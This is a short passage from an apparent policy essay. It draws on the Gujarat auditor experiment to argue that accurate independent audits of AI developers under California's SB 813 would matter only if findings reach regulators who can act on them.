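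Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. SB 813 does not require an IVO to send its findings to the state, and the state could not penalize a developer for a bad finding alone. If California copied Gujarat's method of choosing and paying auditors but changed nothing else, it might get more accurate reports that developers were free to ignore. The recommendations Newsom released in November would send the findings to regulators and let them act on the most serious ones, which is closer to the conditions under which the experiment worked.
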